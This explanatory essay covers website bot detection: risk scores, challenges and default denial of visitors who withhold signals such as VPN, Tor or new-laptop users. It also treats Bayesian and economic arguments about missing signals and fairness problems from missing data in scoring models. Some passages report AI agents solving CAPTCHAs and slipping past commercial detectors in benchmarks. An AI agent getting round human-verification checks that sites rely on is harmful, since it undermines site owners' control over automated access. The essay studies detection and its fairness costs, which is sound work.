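# When showing too little looks like being a bot: how human-versus-AI checks treat people who withhold signals

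## How websites decide whether a visitor is a person

Websites serve both people and bots, which are programs that act on a service automatically. Many bots are useful to the sites they visit, such as the crawlers search engines use to index pages. Others register fake accounts, copy databases, buy up tickets for resale or try out stolen passwords. Site owners have tried to keep harmful bots out since the 1990s, a practice now called bot detection, bot management or human verification. It depends on signals, meaning anything a system observes or receives about a visitor and uses to judge whether a person is present. Examples include the path of a mouse pointer, a network address and a login.

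Many websites rely on specialist firms to judge whether a visitor is a person. Cloudflare relays and filters traffic for a large number of websites, and Google offers reCAPTCHA. Such firms do not publish their models in full, but their manuals for site owners show fairly well how they judge a visit.

### From request to decision

A device cannot load a web page without revealing some information to the server. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) sorts the signals available to the server into three groups. Passive client signals come with every request. They are the IP address, which tells the network where to send the reply, and usually the details of the encrypted connection. Active client signals are optional information the browser sends, often without the user noticing, such as login credentials or the User-Agent header, a line of text with the browser's name and version.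 Server signals come from the server's side, such as the local time and the location of the machine that handled the request.

A script inside the page can collect much more. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) lists cursor paths, scroll rhythm, typing rhythm, the type of device, the reputation of the address, and the browser fingerprint, which is the combination of settings and features that distinguishes one browser from another. Google's version also uses any Google cookies it finds. Most of this information reaches the server only if the browser runs the script. Because visitors control their browsers, they can falsify much of it. For example, a bot can send the User-Agent header of an ordinary browser.

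The next step is to turn these signals into a score. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a scale from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). In the full version of the product, several detectors contribute to the score. One compares the request with a database of known malicious fingerprints and assigns a 1 for a confident match. Another, which is optional, learns what traffic normally looks like on the particular site and gives outliers a 1. A small invisible script checks for headless browsers, which a program controls without opening a window. Most scores between 2 and 99 come from a machine-learning model that uses headers, session characteristics and browser signals. The model estimates the probability that the client is human, and Cloudflare maps this onto the scale, labelling 2 to 29 "likely automated" and 30 to 99 "likely human". A cookie then smooths the score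 across a user's requests so that fewer real people are mistaken for bots, though visitors who block cookies presumably don't get this correction.

The site owner sets the threshold at which a score triggers action. Google's manual *reCAPTCHA v3* describes a version that scores visits from 0.0 (very likely a bot) to 1.0. It gives 0.5 as a default threshold and advises owners to watch their own traffic before choosing one. On Cloudflare, the owner writes a rule, such as one that applies to every request scoring under 30.

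If the ticket buyer scores well, the page loads. If the score is doubtful, the site can impose a challenge, an extra test such as a puzzle or a phone check. Cloudflare's *Actions* lists one kind that the browser completes on its own and another that requires the visitor to act, such as by clicking a button. The system blocks anyone who does not pass. The site can also apply a rate limit, a cap on how much one visitor may do in a given time. In Cloudflare's example, a server that allows ten requests a second from an ordinary address might allow a hundred from an address that many people appear to share. Finally, the site can refuse the request and send the browser an error code, usually 403, or 429 if the visitor has exceeded a rate limit.

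Wherever the owner sets the threshold, the system will make mistakes. It will sometimes treat a real person as a bot (a wrongful refusal, or false positive) and sometimes let an unwanted bot through (a missed bot, or false negative). A stricter threshold produces more wrongful refusals and fewer missed bots, and a looser one does the reverse.

The mix of errors also depends on the base rate, the share of all visitors who are bots. Suppose a detector flags 90% of bots and 2% of people. If 500 of 1,000 visitors are bots, it flags 450 bots and 10 people. If only 10 of the 1,000 are bots, it flags 9 bots and about 20 people, so most of the visitors it flags are human. Published figures give only a rough idea of the base rate on any one site. Rijo reports that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages across Cloudflare's network in the week to 5 June 2026, but that figure counts requests rather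 than visitors, and one busy crawler can make as many requests as thousands of readers.

### Opacity and where it comes from

The published scales place a visitor about whom the system knows little on the same line between bot and human as everyone else. Cloudflare reserves a score of 0 for requests that it never evaluated. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* lists five standard reason codes that can accompany a score. The only one that expresses low confidence is for a site with too little traffic, and none is for a visitor who shows too little. Google treats gaps on its own side differently. According to Rijo, once the free quota of a million assessments a month is used up, reCAPTCHA v3 gives every visitor a fixed and very favourable score of 0.9.

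Opacity means showing few or none of the signals a system expects, whether by choice or not. An opaque visitor may be a person or a program, and among people opacity has three causes.

Some people withhold signals on purpose. A virtual private network (VPN) replaces the user's IP address with one belonging to the VPN company. Tor, a free anonymity network, passes traffic through several volunteers' computers, so the site receives only the last one's address. Anti-fingerprinting browsers hide or standardise the details that would make a machine recognisable. Cloudflare warns in its troubleshooting notes that ad blockers can stop its challenge scripts from loading and that VPN extensions might set off additional checks. Mauro Migliardi, a computer scientist at Padua University, says in *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people who clear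 everything then "look like a machine".

Other people are willing to show signals but lack them. A new laptop has no cookies. Someone who has never had an account with a service has no record of good conduct there, and someone without a smartphone cannot complete a check that runs on one.

Other people are hidden by their equipment or surroundings. Mobile operators, schools and employers often put many users behind one IP address, so the traffic from that address is heavy and varied. A blind person using a screen reader, software that reads the page aloud and takes keyboard commands, may produce no pointer movements. Cloudflare notes that some people don't know their connection runs through a proxy, an intermediary that makes requests on their behalf.

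A refused visitor's options depend on why the site sees so few signals from them. Someone who chose to use a VPN can get in by switching it off, but only by giving up some privacy. That doesn't help the owner of the new laptop, and an employee whose company routes all traffic through a proxy usually can't turn the proxy off. The server may receive much the same sparse request from all of them, and from bot operators who hide their signals because they expect to be blocked.

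### From distorted text to device attestation

The earliest well-known check already treated a missing answer as a sign of automation. In 1997 people were using programs to flood the search engine AltaVista with submissions through Add-URL, a form that let anyone submit a web page for indexing. AltaVista put a picture of distorted text in front of the form. Mark Lillibridge, Martin Abadi, Krishna Bharat and Andrei Broder applied for a patent on the technique in April 1998, titled *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems*. The server draws random characters, bends and recolours them, places them over a background such as a maze, and waits for the visitor to type them. The inventors thought eight characters and a limit of five minutes were sufficient. If no correct answer arrives in time, the server assumes the visitor is an automated agent and drops the connection. It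 therefore treats a person who can't read the picture, or doesn't answer in time, as a program. The patent also provides for spoken riddles and for an early form of exemption based on past behaviour, in which users who behaved responsibly through a trial period could use a password to skip further riddles.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University named such tests CAPTCHAs in 2000, short for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. In 2003 *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, defined one as an automated test that people can pass and current programs cannot. Under their scheme, any program that beat the test would also have solved an open problem in artificial intelligence. Rijo cites a 2023 study with 1,400 participants, by Andrew Searles, Gene Tsudik and colleagues, in which automated solvers got nearly 100% of distorted texts right and people got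 between 50% and 84%. Commercial services will solve ordinary image puzzles for $0.50 to $1.00 per thousand.

Google had by then moved away from the puzzle as the main test. Shet (2014), in *Are you a robot?*, announced a tick-box that would replace the distorted text for many users, with a risk analysis running behind it. In October 2018 reCAPTCHA v3 removed the box too, leaving only a risk score. Most people gained from the change. When Cloudflare introduced its own replacement for the puzzle, Turnstile, in 2022, it reported that the average time in a challenge had fallen from 32 seconds to about one. Visitors who reveal little fared worse, because an invisible score depends on what their browser, address and history reveal, whereas the result of a puzzle depended largely on the answer they gave on the spot.

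Instead of guessing, a website can ask for device attestation, a cryptographic statement from a device about the hardware and software it runs. Apple built a form of it into iPhones and Macs in 2022 as Private Access Tokens. The manufacturer vouches that the device is genuine, an issuer that trusts this check supplies a token, and the website accepts the token if it trusts the issuer. The token is an anonymous credential, so it need not reveal whose device it is. It also doesn't establish who or what is operating the device. If a website requires attestation, people without a recent device from a major brand lack a signal it expects. Cloudflare, which supports such tokens, warns that demanding attestation would exclude older devices and their users. It proposes that anyone, anywhere, should be able to build their own device and browser and still get access to the Web, and that the effort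 should stop if attestation by particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal.

### Why AI agents upset the arrangement

All these checks are based on two assumptions, that software will fail where people succeed and that visits by software are unwelcome. AI agents weaken both. An AI agent is a bot that chooses its own steps, often on a person's behalf. When a user asks for two seats on Friday, for example, the agent opens the ticket seller's site, compares prices and fills in the form.

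How well agents solve the puzzles depends heavily on the puzzle. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA in a simulated browser. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on average, and four models transcribed distorted text without error. For eight of the ten kinds, the researchers then counted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags behind it also looked like a valid way of solving the puzzle. Under this rule, Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24% on those eight kinds, and the best model scored 45%. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reports that people solved newly designed puzzles on the first attempt 98.8% of the time, while every agent tested did far worse.

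Later reports conflict on whether AI agents can pass CAPTCHAs. Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 got stuck on one while trying to register with an online software index. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, compared that episode with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had finished all forty-eight levels of a CAPTCHA game, and found it hard to know what to believe. The models in Song and colleagues' experiment are no longer the strongest, so their failures are little evidence of how long any puzzle will keep agents out. Distorted text, at least, no longer separates people from capable agents. Checking how a visitor solves the puzzle works better for now, but it relies on behavioural signals again, and a person who navigates by keyboard or switch may not produce the expected mouse drag. Agents also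 tend to run in ordinary browsers, and Wang (2026), in *FP-Agent*, found that Cloudflare's detection caught only one of the seven agents tested.

A harder problem is that many of these agents have a legitimate purpose. The AltaVista patent describes a way to deny access to agents "operating on behalf of users", but few users relied on such agents in 1998. Cloudflare now argues that an AI assistant that books concert tickets is not meaningfully different from the person who would otherwise have booked them by hand, and that sites face wanted bots as well as unwanted humans. Cloudflare sells tools for managing this traffic and has an interest in how site owners frame the problem, but its example is sound. A site that blocks the assistant has correctly identified a bot but has still lost a customer. Publishers, however, have good reason to object to agents, because when one fetches an article,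 the publisher cannot tell whether the text will serve one reader or help train a model that serves a million.

### The forms of default denial

Default denial means refusing or blocking a visitor because signals are missing, without evidence of harmful behaviour. Vendors describe it openly. HUMAN Security's *Why was I blocked?*, a help page from a bot-detection company, lists six possible reasons for a block. Three concern what the visitor or their software may have done: malicious software on the machine, automation tools, and an unusual volume of requests. The other three are disabled JavaScript (the language in which page scripts run), disabled cookies, and privacy products that interfere with either. In those cases, a visitor can be blocked just for arriving without the expected signals.

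The bluntest response is the silent block, where the page fails to load and the visitor gets an error code or nothing intelligible. A milder response is invisible to the visitor. Google recommends that sites act behind the scenes on low scores, such as by sending risky comments to moderation or processing sales that are probably real before the rest. This is a sound approach in that it spares people puzzles and outright refusals. But a person whose comment is held for moderation may never learn that it was held because of a score, and so wouldn't know to object.

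A visitor who is challenged endlessly is in effect refused, even though no one decided to refuse them. Cloudflare's *Challenge solve issues* acknowledges that a challenge can keep reappearing unsolved, and says this happens in specific cases where the system detects "strong bot signals". The causes it lists include unstable networks, unsupported browsers, browser extensions and disabled JavaScript. A weak connection is hardly a strong sign of a bot, but it prevents the test from finishing, and the system then sets the test again. Even a challenge that browsers normally complete without the visitor's help blocks anyone whose browser cannot run it.

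When a site forces visitors to log in, it uses their identity to make up for missing signals. Cloudflare expects that if current methods become less effective, more sites will require an account before showing any content, or tie access to some other stable identifier. Visitors could then no longer read a few articles free without identifying themselves, which would be hardest on people who withhold signals to avoid being identified. Checks already appear during ordinary reading and searching. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Also Asking To Verify You Are Human*, shared a user's screenshot of Bing requiring the user to tick a box before it showed search results. He could not reproduce this himself, but noted that Google now does it often.

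When a request lacks half the usual signals, the ticket seller from the earlier example cannot tell from the missing signals alone whether it comes from a reseller's bot, a Tor user or someone with a new laptop. The seller must decide whether a missing signal should count against the visitor, and what the system should do next if doubt remains.

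## When a missing signal is evidence of a bot

A missing signal is evidence of a bot when bots lack the signal more often than people do. Suppose the ticket seller's site receives 1,000 visits, 700 by people and 300 by bots. Of the visits by people, 10% are opaque, some because the visitor uses Tor and others because the visitor has a new laptop. Of the visits by bots, 60% are opaque, because the bots' operators either didn't bother to supply the usual signals or have something to hide. That makes 70 opaque visits by people and 180 by bots, so bots account for 72% of the opaque visits.

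With these invented figures, suspicion is reasonable. Before looking at any signals, the seller should put the chance that a visit comes from a bot at the base rate, 30%. Missing signals raise that chance to 72%. A full set of signals lowers it to 16%, since bots make 120 of the other 750 visits. Denying visits with missing signals by default would stop 180 of the 300 bots, but it would also refuse 70 people who had done nothing wrong. Still, a seller who ignored the missing signals would lose useful information.

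### How much a missing signal reveals

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability with new evidence, generalizes this calculation. The site starts with the odds of bot to person, here 3 to 7, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of bots that are opaque divided by the share of people who are. Here the ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6, so the odds become 18 to 7, which is the same 72% probability. With a ratio of 6, an opaque visitor is more likely to be a bot than a person on any site where bots make more than one visit in seven. If bots make only one visit in ten, most opaque visitors are people, because the same percentages give 90 opaque people and 60 opaque bots per 1,000 visits.

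A site can easily overstate the evidence by counting one gap several times. A visitor who disables JavaScript, for example, withholds cursor paths, typing rhythm and much of the browser fingerprint at once. If the site treats these as three independent gaps, each with a ratio of 6, it multiplies the odds by 216 and puts the probability that the visitor is a bot at 99%. But the visitor made only one choice, and if disabling JavaScript has a ratio of 6, the right figure is still 72%.

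The ratio also changes when bot operators respond to the rule. A refused bot earns its operator nothing, so the operator has a reason to supply the missing signals. Suppose the people carry on as before, but fewer and fewer bots stay opaque:

| Share of bots that are opaque | Opaque bots | Opaque people | Bots among opaque visits | Bots among transparent visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 180 | 70 | 72% | 16% |
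| 15% | 45 | 70 | 39% | 29% |
| 5% | 15 | 70 | 18% | 31% |

If 15% of bots stay opaque, default denial refuses more people than bots, and 255 bots pass as transparent. Transparency is then little evidence that a visitor is a person, because bots make 29% of transparent visits, almost the same as their share of all visits. If only 5% of bots stay opaque, a missing signal becomes weak evidence of a person, because opaque visitors are less likely than average to be bots. The rule refuses the same 70 people in every case, while the number of bots it stops falls from 180 to 15.

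A site owner rarely knows which of these situations applies. As Fortune (2026) points out, detection systems can only measure traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known signature, and some AI agents use browsers that mimic people. The resulting undercount makes the base rate look too low. It probably also makes the likelihood ratio look too high, because the bots a site identifies are mostly crude ones, which are the most likely to lack signals. In the extreme case, an owner who labels visitors as bots because they lack signals will find that all the labelled bots lack signals.

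### Whether bots already supply the signals

Tests with known bots avoid this circularity. Cloudflare's detection caught only one of seven AI agents in Wang's test, which suggests that agents in ordinary browsers already supply most of what a site expects. Other detectors may do better. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compares Proof of Human, a detector the company sells, with four competing products: Google's reCAPTCHA v3, Cloudflare's Turnstile, FingerprintJS Pro and hCaptcha's 99.9% Passive Mode. Three types of bot, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, attempted five web tasks ten times each, for a total of 150 sessions per detector. In one task, the bot had to enter a name, click a star rating and write a review of at least 50 characters, and the detector gave its verdict when the bot submitted the form. The detectors caught the bots in 33% to 87%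 of sessions.

Even the weakest detector caught a third of the bot sessions, so missing signals or odd behaviour still expose bots fairly often. Roundtable designed the test and entered its own product, which is a reason to discount the ranking. A more serious limitation is that bots carried out all 750 sessions. The benchmark therefore did not measure how often detectors wrongly refuse people, and a detector that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%.

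Roundtable does publish a figure for people on its product page, *Invisible, continuous verification*. The page reports that Proof of Human detects 98.8% of agents and wrongly flags 0.2% of legitimate users in sessions held back for testing. On the ticket site, these rates would mean catching about 296 of the 300 bots and wrongly flagging one or two of the 700 people. That would be an excellent result, but if the legitimate users in the test all used ordinary browsers with scripts enabled, we can't tell from the 0.2% how often the product would flag the 70 opaque people. It relies on more than 150 behavioural features, and a visitor who blocks scripts may supply hardly any of them.

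Bots can supply some signals more easily than others. hCaptcha, which sells challenges, says that a web firewall's bot manager is likely to miss over 90% of requests from residential proxies, which relay traffic through home internet connections. If that is roughly right, many bots already arrive from addresses that look like a person's. hCaptcha also reports that its challenges regularly cut total attack volume by 70% to 90% in 2026, and it expects the remaining differences between AI models and people to help detection for years. But it has a product to sell too, and the conflicting reports that Schneier compared don't settle whether it is right. For now, a missing answer to a challenge is probably better evidence of a bot than an unusual address, although some people can't complete the challenge either.

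### The unravelling argument

Economists have a more ambitious argument for suspicion, based on the motives of those who stay silent. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, and Sanford Grossman, in an article on warranties the same year, independently developed it in work on sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011), a law professor's article, retells the argument with a standard example, a sealed crate of oranges.

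Suppose a seller has a crate of oranges, and every number from 1 to 100 is equally likely. The seller may keep quiet about the number but cannot safely lie, because the buyer will count the oranges on delivery and the penalties for lying are stiff. At first, a buyer who hears nothing expects about 50 oranges and offers a price to match. Sellers with more than 50 then do better by disclosing the number. Once they do, buyers realise that a silent seller has 50 or fewer, and they expect about 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 now disclose, and the expected number falls to 13. This continues until only a seller with a single orange has nothing to gain by disclosing, so buyers are right to assume the worst of any seller who stays silent.

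On the ticket site, people with old accounts and clean records would show them first and get in quickly. Bots would then make up a larger share of the remaining visitors, so the site would treat those visitors worse, and people with weaker evidence would start to show theirs too. In the end, only visitors with something to hide would withhold their signals. If the argument applied in full, default denial would almost never refuse an innocent person, because any innocent person could avoid it by showing the signals.

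The argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers can check it, that every seller can disclose, and that a bad crate is the only reason to stay silent. None of these assumptions holds in general for opaque people.

For people who are opaque on purpose, disclosure means giving up privacy. Peppet cites Gregory Lewis's research on eBay car auctions, which found that the burden of disclosure matters. Photographs of a car's exterior are easy to post and easy to check when the buyer collects the car. Sellers therefore post them, and buyers take a missing photograph as a sign that the seller has something to hide. As disclosure becomes more burdensome, sellers stop disclosing, and a gap in the listing is then weaker evidence of a bad car.

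Websites also often can't verify what a browser sends, whereas a buyer can count the oranges in a crate. Richard Posner, the American judge whom Peppet credits with first applying the argument to privacy, made an exception for cases where "the signal is easily faked". The 255 bots that pass as transparent in the earlier example are like sellers who lie about their crates without being caught. Device attestation is harder to fake, but it verifies only the device.

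The third premise fails for people who have nothing to disclose. Suppose one orange seller in ten has no way to count the oranges and must stay silent. The process then stops early. Buyers expect 24 or 25 oranges from a silent seller, so sellers who know they have more than that disclose. Sellers with 24 or fewer stay silent and benefit from being mixed in with those who can't count. The uncounted crates hold about 50 oranges on average, so their sellers get roughly half of what they are worth. Someone with a new laptop and no account is in the same position, because the site judges them partly by the bots that withhold signals to look like them.

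People also stay silent for reasons other than guilt. Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022), in *I Prefer Not To Say*, consider a health insurer that invites customers to share data from a fitness app. People who wear smartwatches tend to exercise more, so a refusal to share is some evidence of lower fitness. But some customers refuse because they value their privacy, so an insurer that treats every refusal as a sign of poor fitness may be right on average but wrong about a runner who dislikes being tracked. In the paper's experiments on real data, models without safeguards could give people who withheld optional data results that were almost 20% worse, on average, than their other details justified.

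People don't always treat silence as bad news, even when it is. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender could disclose private information or keep quiet, and a receiver acted on whatever the sender disclosed. The researchers also compared the players' stated beliefs with their actions. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, much as the theory predicts. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out, unless they received repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions.

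The experiment gives some support to suspicious site owners. Receivers who trusted silence too much made mistakes, and bot operators probably look for the same leniency in websites. But all the senders had information they could disclose, unlike a person with no history. Site owners who admit a harmful bot may well find out from the damage, while people they wrongly refuse usually leave without complaining. Experience will therefore tend to make owners more suspicious, whether or not the suspicion is justified.

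### How voluntary disclosure becomes compulsory

A site owner who believes the unravelling argument can hurt visitors by refusing them, even where the argument's premises fail. Peppet is mainly concerned with how unravelling affects people who would rather not disclose. Progressive, an American insurer, offered drivers up to 25% off their premiums if they let a monitor in the car record their speed and driving habits. The offer was voluntary, but as more safe drivers accept, an insurer has more reason to suspect those who refuse, and a refusal may come to look like an admission of bad driving. According to a review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, people who try to keep secrets end up looking as if they have "something to hide".

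Peppet's clearest example is Global Rainmakers, a biometrics company that was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of Leon to control access to banks, buses and medical centres. Convicted criminals would have to enrol, and the company expected others to volunteer for the convenience. Its chief development officer, Jeff Carter, thought everyone would eventually join because opting out "puts more of a flag on you". A student of Peppet's also felt pressure to disclose personal information when another woman applying for the same jobs was telling every interviewer that she did not plan to have children in the next five years, and the student felt she should say something similar.

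The pressure to supply signals grows as more people give in to it. Suppose that, in the 1,000 visits to the ticket site, most of the opaque people start supplying signals, so that only 2% of people stay opaque, while 60% of bots still do. The opaque visits now come from 14 people and 180 bots, and bots' share of them rises from 72% to 93%. The site has much more reason to suspect those 14 people, even though only other people's behaviour has changed. Similarly, arriving without device attestation could look more suspicious as more people get devices that can supply it.

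Peppet argues that privacy law was unprepared for this because it focused on giving people control over their information. People can still be pressured to reveal information they control. A VPN user has every right to hide their IP address, but that right is of little use if the site then won't load. Peppet also doubts that the known limits on unravelling will protect privacy for long, since technology keeps making information easier to disclose and verify.

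Peppet acknowledges a serious objection. Bad drivers who hide their records leave good drivers to cover the cost, and it isn't obvious that bad drivers have a right to do so. The objection is stronger for a reseller's bot, which has no privacy to protect, and weaker for the 14 people, who burden no one by withholding signals. Peppet considers three kinds of legal rule that could reduce the pressure to disclose, which he calls "don't ask", "don't tell" and "don't use". On the ticket site, a "don't use" rule might let the seller ask for a cookie but not count a missing one against the visitor.

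### When bots withhold signals on purpose

Such a rule would protect people who have no cookie, but it would also reward bots for deleting theirs. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem using the example of an American college that accepts scores from two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Each score is either high or low, and applicants may report one or both. The college would like to accept an applicant who took only the ACT and did well, but it can't distinguish that applicant from one who also took the SAT, did badly and left the score out, so it must accept both or reject both. In this example, the rule with the fewest errors rejects everyone who reports only a high ACT score, although the college would accept those who took only the ACT if nobody could hide a result.

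If every applicant had taken both tests, the college could reject anyone who left a score out, and everyone would report both. The difficulty is that some applicants really do have only one score. Similarly, a website could safely require a signal that every person had, but there are few such signals, if any.

The researchers call a classifier truthful if withholding information can never improve a person's result. Formally, f(x) must be at least as high as f(x′) whenever someone with the record x could produce the record x′ by leaving something out. A designer loses nothing by considering only truthful classifiers, because if people hide whatever hurts them, any other classifier makes the same decisions as some truthful one. When the designer knows how common each type of record is among good and bad applicants, a standard method for dividing a network finds the truthful classifier with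 the fewest errors. Each possible record is a point in the network, and the method divides the points into "accept" and "reject" without rejecting any full record while accepting a version of it with parts missing.

For larger numbers of features, the researchers adapt logistic regression, a common way of turning many inputs into one probability. They give every feature a positive value and a positive weight, so revealing a feature can only raise the score, and a visitor who reveals nothing gets the lowest possible score. This version performed best in their experiments when the model had to use many features, as a bot detector usually does.

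This reasoning can justify refusing opaque visitors even when most of them are people. Suppose the ticket site uses a cookie to look up each visitor's past conduct, and the 1,000 visits divide as follows:

| Record linked to the cookie | People | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 600 | 40 |
| Bad | 30 | 240 |
| None | 70 | 20 |

A stronger argument for default denial than the 72% figure is that bots would adapt to a looser rule. If the site refuses only visitors with bad records, it admits the 90 with no record, 70 of whom are people. When nobody hides anything, this rule makes 90 errors by refusing 30 people and admitting 60 bots. But anyone can delete a cookie, and once visitors with bad records do so, the site admits everyone, including all 300 bots. If it admits only visitors with good records, it refuses 100 people and admits 40 bots, for a total of 140 errors. The stricter rule is therefore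 better if both kinds of error are equally bad, which they may not be.

However, this argument relies on the model's assumption that an applicant can leave out a low score but can't forge a high one. If the operators of the 240 bots with bad records can forge good ones, the stricter rule misses 280 bots and still refuses 100 people. That is 380 errors, compared with 300 if the site admitted everybody. So although default denial works against bots that can only hide their records, it can do more harm than good against bots that can fabricate them.

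The method also needs past examples in which people reported everything they had and the designer knows the right decision for each. A college might be able to assemble such records, but a website's logs already include bots that were hiding signals, and the owner often doesn't know which visits came from bots.

Another limitation is that the college can only accept or reject. A site with only those two choices that admits visitors who reveal nothing must admit everyone, because anyone who can delete a cookie can look like them. If the site can instead give such visitors limited access, a bot that deletes its cookie gains only that.

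## How scoring models turn missing values into a penalty, and how to remove it

The ticket seller's logs have many missing values. Most scoring models multiply each signal by a weight and add up the results, so they can't handle a missing value. An engineer therefore chooses a value to fill each gap, usually as a minor step before training. That choice can raise or lower the score of everyone who arrives without the signal, even if the seller never decided how to treat them.

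### Three kinds of missing data

The harm the choice does depends on why the values are missing. The statistician Donald Rubin set out the standard classification in 1976. Data are missing completely at random when a gap has nothing to do with the visitor. For example, the seller's server might crash for a minute and lose the pointer paths of everyone on the site. The remaining records are still a fair sample of all visits.

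Data are called "missing at random" when the chance of a gap depends only on information the site still has. Suppose one old browser fails to run the pointer script on a third of visits, regardless of who is using it. Every request includes the browser's name, so the site can compare that browser's users who have a pointer path with those who don't.

Data are missing not at random when their absence depends on the hidden value itself. For example, a reseller's bot deletes its cookie because the cookie links to a record of bulk purchases. The remaining cookies then underrepresent bulk buyers.

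*Fairness without Imputation* (Jeong, Wang and Calmon, 2021) states that most gaps in real data are of this last kind, although theoretical studies often assume an easier one. It also proves that the kind can change with the group under study. For example, if phones lose 20% of their cookies by pure chance and laptops lose 5%, the gaps are completely random within each group but not across all visitors, because a missing cookie makes it more likely that the visitor is using a phone.

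A site can't tell from its own logs which kind of gap it has, because it would need the missing values to find out. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) addresses the same problem in hiring, where applicants may volunteer sensitive personal details so that others can check a system for bias, and members of a minority may volunteer less often. The paper suggests, among other things, reporting a range based on worst-case assumptions about those who don't volunteer. If the ticket seller could label the 750 transparent visits but none of the 250 opaque ones, this method would give a base rate between 12% and 37%.

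### What a model can do with a gap

The simplest option is to drop the incomplete record. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models that predict surgical outcomes, found 114 studies that reported missing data. Of these, 22 dropped incomplete records and 93 filled in the gaps, 45 of those with a simple method such as an average.

On the ticket site, dropping incomplete records would remove a quarter of the visits from the training data and cut the apparent share of bots from 30% to 16%. The seller would also still have to handle live visitors with missing signals. A model that needs every signal can't score someone without a cookie, and if the software around it treats a missing score as a failed check by default, that person gets an error page.

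*When Listwise Deletion Works* (2026) argues that the decision to drop incomplete records should depend on the cause of the gaps rather than their type. Textbooks often advise against dropping records unless the gaps are completely random, but a regression on complete records can give the right answer when an input is missing because of its own value. It can go wrong when the outcome affects which records are complete, even if the data count as missing at random. Bot detection has this second problem because the outcome is whether the visitor is a bot, and bots have their own reasons for withholding signals.

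Another option is imputation, filling each gap with a plausible value. The crudest choice is zero, but a simple bot also produces zero for the distance a pointer has travelled, so a person who blocks the script gets the same entry as a program that never moved the pointer. An average fits some people better than others. Suppose a database fault erases some visitors' histories. Of those affected, 80% are newcomers, who average 10 past visits, and 20% are regulars, who average 60. The best single value to fill in is the overall average, 20, which overstates the typical newcomer's history by 10 visits and understates the typical regular's by 40.

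Jeong and colleagues give a formula for this unfairness, measured as the difference between the two groups' average squared errors:

|(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)² + (V₀ − V₁)|

Here p is each group's share of the missing values, m is its average and V is its variance, which measures how widely its members differ. If the variances are equal, the example gives 0.6 × 50², or 1,500. The unfairness arises even though values are missing completely at random within each group and the filled-in value is the best one available.

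Jeong and colleagues suggest filling gaps with a separate average for each group, where that is legal and ethical. But *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) shows that under many patterns of missing data, this makes the filled-in values less fair than a single average would. The group members whose values are known may differ from those whose values are missing. Unfairness can also enter after training, if engineers fill gaps with an average in the training data but the live system fills them with zeros. No method of filling gaps is safe for every purpose, because, as Jeong and colleagues prove, two types of model can need different filled-in values to be both fair and accurate.

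An engineer can add a "missing" flag instead of disguising the gap. The flag is an extra input that is 1 if the signal is absent and 0 otherwise. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) shows how this works in a linear model. Each signal that is present adds its value times a weight, and each missing signal adds a fixed penalty, which the model learns from past data. On the 1,000 visits, a logistic regression with only this flag would learn to multiply the odds of a bot by 13.5 when signals are missing, which raises a visitor's probability of being a bot from 16% to 72%. Nobody at the ticket company chose the 13.5, which follows from the 180 bots and 70 people among the opaque visits and the 120 bots and 630 people among the rest.

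Decision trees can handle missing values without filling them in. A tree sorts visitors with a series of questions, such as whether the pointer moved more than 200 pixels. In one method, used by the popular program XGBoost among others, training sends everyone without an answer down whichever side of each question best fits the past data. If most past visitors without a pointer path were bots, a person who blocks scripts goes down the same branch as programs that kept the pointer still. Training chose the later questions on that branch because they worked for sorting those programs, so a quick checkout might count against this person but not against visitors on the other branch.

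### Unequal gaps and unequal errors

These penalties fall unevenly because some groups have more missing values than others. Jeong and colleagues examined a survey that followed more than 23,000 American high school students. The parents' answers had 6–7% more missing values for Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students than for White and Asian students. On questions about a second caregiver the difference was 15%, because more of these students live with a single parent. According to Feng and colleagues, 51.0% of these students did not report the second caregiver's education, compared with 35.5% of White and Asian students. A flag that marks this answer as missing therefore carries some information about race and family structure, even if neither is an input to the model.

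As a remedy, Jeong and colleagues train a set of decision trees to minimise a weighted sum of errors and unfairness. The training also determines which branch missing values follow. They compared the trees with three existing fairness methods on the student survey, American census records and COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffended. On COMPAS, the trees were the most accurate at any given level of unfairness. On the census data, they roughly tied with one existing method. On the student survey, they were more accurate when some unfairness was acceptable, but one existing method came closer to eliminating unfairness. The existing methods' results depended heavily on how the researchers had filled in the missing values.

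A site that measures such differences only on visitors with complete records can get a misleading result, as Zhang and Long (2021) show in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*. They define unfairness as the difference between two groups' average prediction errors, and prove limits on how far an estimate from complete records can stray from the true figure for the whole population. Weighting can correct the estimate. If phone visits are half as likely as laptop visits to leave a complete record, each complete phone record should count twice as much as a laptop one. With the right weights, the estimate approaches the true figure as the number of complete records grows, and its accuracy depends most on the number from the smaller group.

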